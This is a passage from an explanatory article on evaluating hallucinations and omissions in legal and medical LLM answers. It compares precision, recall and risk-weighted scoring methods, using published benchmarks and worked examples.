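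Hand grading is hard to repeat each time a product changes. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal technology site LLRX, warns that the audit appears to have tested older versions of the products. Repeating the audit would take weeks of lawyers' time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that even a narrow warrant benchmark with 250 prompts would need 125 to 250 expert hours, and difficult items could take longer. A simple support score can easily be repeated after every update, gives the same result under the same rules, and can catch an invented case or statute.

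Richer labels may also be less consistent. In the audit, a fourth person re-graded 48 answers and chose the same outcome for 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77), but there were only three possible outcomes. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect less agreement on inferential support, later treatment by other courts and the stage of a case than on whether a source exists. They suggest letting an LLM propose labels and having an expert confirm those for high-risk claims. This seems sensible, provided that the LLM also identifies which claims are high-risk, because a lawyer would never see the 30-day answer if the LLM labelled it low-risk.

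### Precision rewards saying less

FActScore and most similar metrics measure only precision, so they don't penalise an answer for leaving out necessary information. A summary of Mrs Lee's note that said only "Mrs Lee, 71, came to the clinic with palpitations" would have a precision of 1.00. If her doctor needed to know the symptom, the new drug, the existing drug and the follow-up date, the summary's recall would be 0.25, because it includes only one of those four facts.

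*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) shows the problem in real legal answers. Three models each answered 21 questions from the writing test under three kinds of prompt. Law faculty marked the 189 answers out of 100, and a law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent. The table shows four of the nine combinations of model and prompt, with mentions averaged over 21 answers.

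| Model and prompt | Exam score | Mentions per answer | False mentions | Correct mentions per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, question only | 29.8 | 32.4 | 34.7% | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 16.2 | 4.9 | 11.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, question only | 22.3 | 6.9 | 14.6% | 5.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with examples and statutes | 37.1 | 17.0 | 5.1% | 16.1 |

Experts gave o3's answers nearly twice the marks they gave GPT-4o's, and o3's answers contained about five times as many correct mentions. But the share of mentions that were false was also about three times as high for o3, so a metric based on precision alone would rank GPT-4o's weaker answers higher. Recall alone would also be a poor guide, because a lawyer would still have to find the 11 or so false mentions in a typical o3 answer.

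Making more correct mentions doesn't always mean making a larger share of false ones. With example answers and the relevant statutes in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus made more correct mentions and a smaller share of false ones, and got the highest exam score. All three models are old now. The graduate checked whether each source was real and any quotation accurate, but not whether the source helped the argument.

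*L-FRESco* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a recall score for legal analysis. Its method, "decompose-then-compare", reverses the usual direction of the check by splitting a reference analysis into atomic claims and measuring how similar they are to the claims in the generated text.

For the appeal question, a reference might contain these four claims:

- Ordinary civil cases have a deadline of 30 days.
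- The deadline is 60 days if a federal agency is a party.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency.
- The user should calculate the exact date under Rule 26.

An answer that gave only the ordinary rule would match one claim in four, so a simple recall score would be 0.25. The missing claims would also show why the answer was misleading. VeriScore's version of recall, however, only counts how many claims are supported, so four true statements about the history of the appeal court could earn full recall.

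The similarity comparison could miss a serious error. "The deadline is 30 days if a federal agency is a party" differs from the reference by one number, and a lenient comparison might count it as a match, so a recall score needs a separate accuracy check. In *DLawBench* (2026), models interview a client and write a legal memo. The judge counts a fact as covered if the memo discusses the topic, even incorrectly, and then assesses accuracy separately. It also checks for fabricated facts, but its instructions exclude statute citations from that check, so it wouldn't count an invented statute as a fabrication.

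Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) measure omissions against the facts of the case. They test models that write legal arguments from a list of "factors", facts that matter to the outcome. An LLM extracts the factors from each argument. Any factor absent from the case materials counts as a hallucination, and a separate score measures how many of the available factors the argument used. They also check whether the model declined to argue when it had no factual basis and its instructions told it to abstain.

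The main difficulty with recall is deciding what an answer should contain. A precision score can take its list of claims from the answer, but a patient's record may hold thousands of facts, most of which don't belong in a summary. Physicians chose MedFactEval's key facts beforehand, while in LeMAJ an LLM decides what is missing from each answer when it applies the "missing" tag. Lawyers tend to disagree about relevance, so they may also disagree about whether an omission matters. Scoring against a reference analysis can also penalise a sound argument that reaches the same result by different reasoning.

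That extra work is still worthwhile where a missing fact could change a decision. *LongRecall* (2025), which presents another recall metric for long answers, names medicine and law as fields where completeness is especially important. In MedFactEval, the summaries written with GPT-4o left out about a third of the key facts. A check for false statements would have missed these omissions.

### Counting risky words

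Even a metric that measured both precision and recall would usually give every claim the same weight. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score for medical answers. It looks for words and phrases in six categories:

- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
- statements that a patient should not take a drug or action
- doses and schedules
- advice to seek or avoid urgent care
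- names of high-alert drugs, such as insulin and anticoagulants
- overconfident statements

Each phrase has a weight, which Doshi set by hand. Telling a patient not to seek care has a higher weight than telling them to seek it urgently, and a specific dose change has a higher weight than a general mention of medication. The score for an answer is

score = sum of the weights of the phrases present / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

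Long answers can accumulate more phrases, and the denominator reduces the effect of this on the score. With a natural logarithm, one phrase of weight 1 adds 0.25 to the score of a 20-token answer and 0.16 to that of a 200-token answer. Doshi also measures how similar the answer is to the patient's question, to find risky advice that has little to do with the question.

Doshi tested three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small Google models, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgency cues in 33.5%. The smallest gave them in 13.5% and 0.5%, but 27.5% of its answers told the patient not to take or do something. The middle-sized model used less of this language than either, so its use didn't increase steadily with size. Prompts that invited advice about managing a condition raised the scores substantially. A few answers combined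 risky wording with little relevance to the question.

Doshi states that the score detects wording, not error. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for several hours asks whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room now" would be good advice, but with a weight of 1 it would score about 0.32. "This is probably a strained muscle" could be fatal advice, yet might score zero because it contains none of the listed phrases. Many of the largest model's urgency cues may therefore have been appropriate. The score also can't distinguish 25 mg of metoprolol from 250 mg, because both are doses.

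The relevance measure doesn't solve this. A patient with a blood pressure of 170/100 asks whether to take extra medication. The answer "Yes, take extra blood pressure medication" would count as relevant because it closely resembles the question, even if the extra dose were dangerous.

Doshi presents the score as a way to compare models, not to detect hallucinations, so its name is misleading. It could still help in choosing which answers a clinician reads first, since the phrase list takes almost no compute and gives the same result each time. But sorting answers by risky wording would put some of the most dangerous ones last, including false reassurance that uses none of the phrases.

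### Weighting the errors instead

A better measure of harm would first find the errors and then weight them. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose this for law:

weighted error = sum of the weights of the claims without warrant / sum of the weights of all claims

High-risk claims include those about deadlines, eligibility, custody, detention and immigration status. Medium-risk claims may affect planning, and low-risk claims are background unlikely to change what the user does. Test designers and legally trained reviewers should set the weights before anyone scores an answer.

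The same formula would also work for the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen. Suppose the three background claims each have a weight of 1, and the claims about stomach ulcers and pregnancy each have a weight of 10. The false pregnancy claim gives a weighted error of 10/23 = 0.43. If the only false claim were instead that ibuprofen is an NSAID, the weighted error would be 1/23 = 0.04. Ordinary precision would be 0.80 in both cases.

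The result depends on the weights. If the high-risk claims had a weight of 5 instead of 10, the two errors would be 0.38 and 0.08. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want researchers to report how their results change under different weights. They leave it to later work to check the weights against real harm to users, so for now a weighted error mostly reflects what the experts believe is dangerous.

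The formula also covers only the claims in the answer. If the chatbot gave the three background facts about ibuprofen and nothing else, the weighted error would be 0, even though a patient with a stomach ulcer would get no warning. To catch this omission, the reviewers would have to list the warnings that a safe answer needs and give each one a weight.
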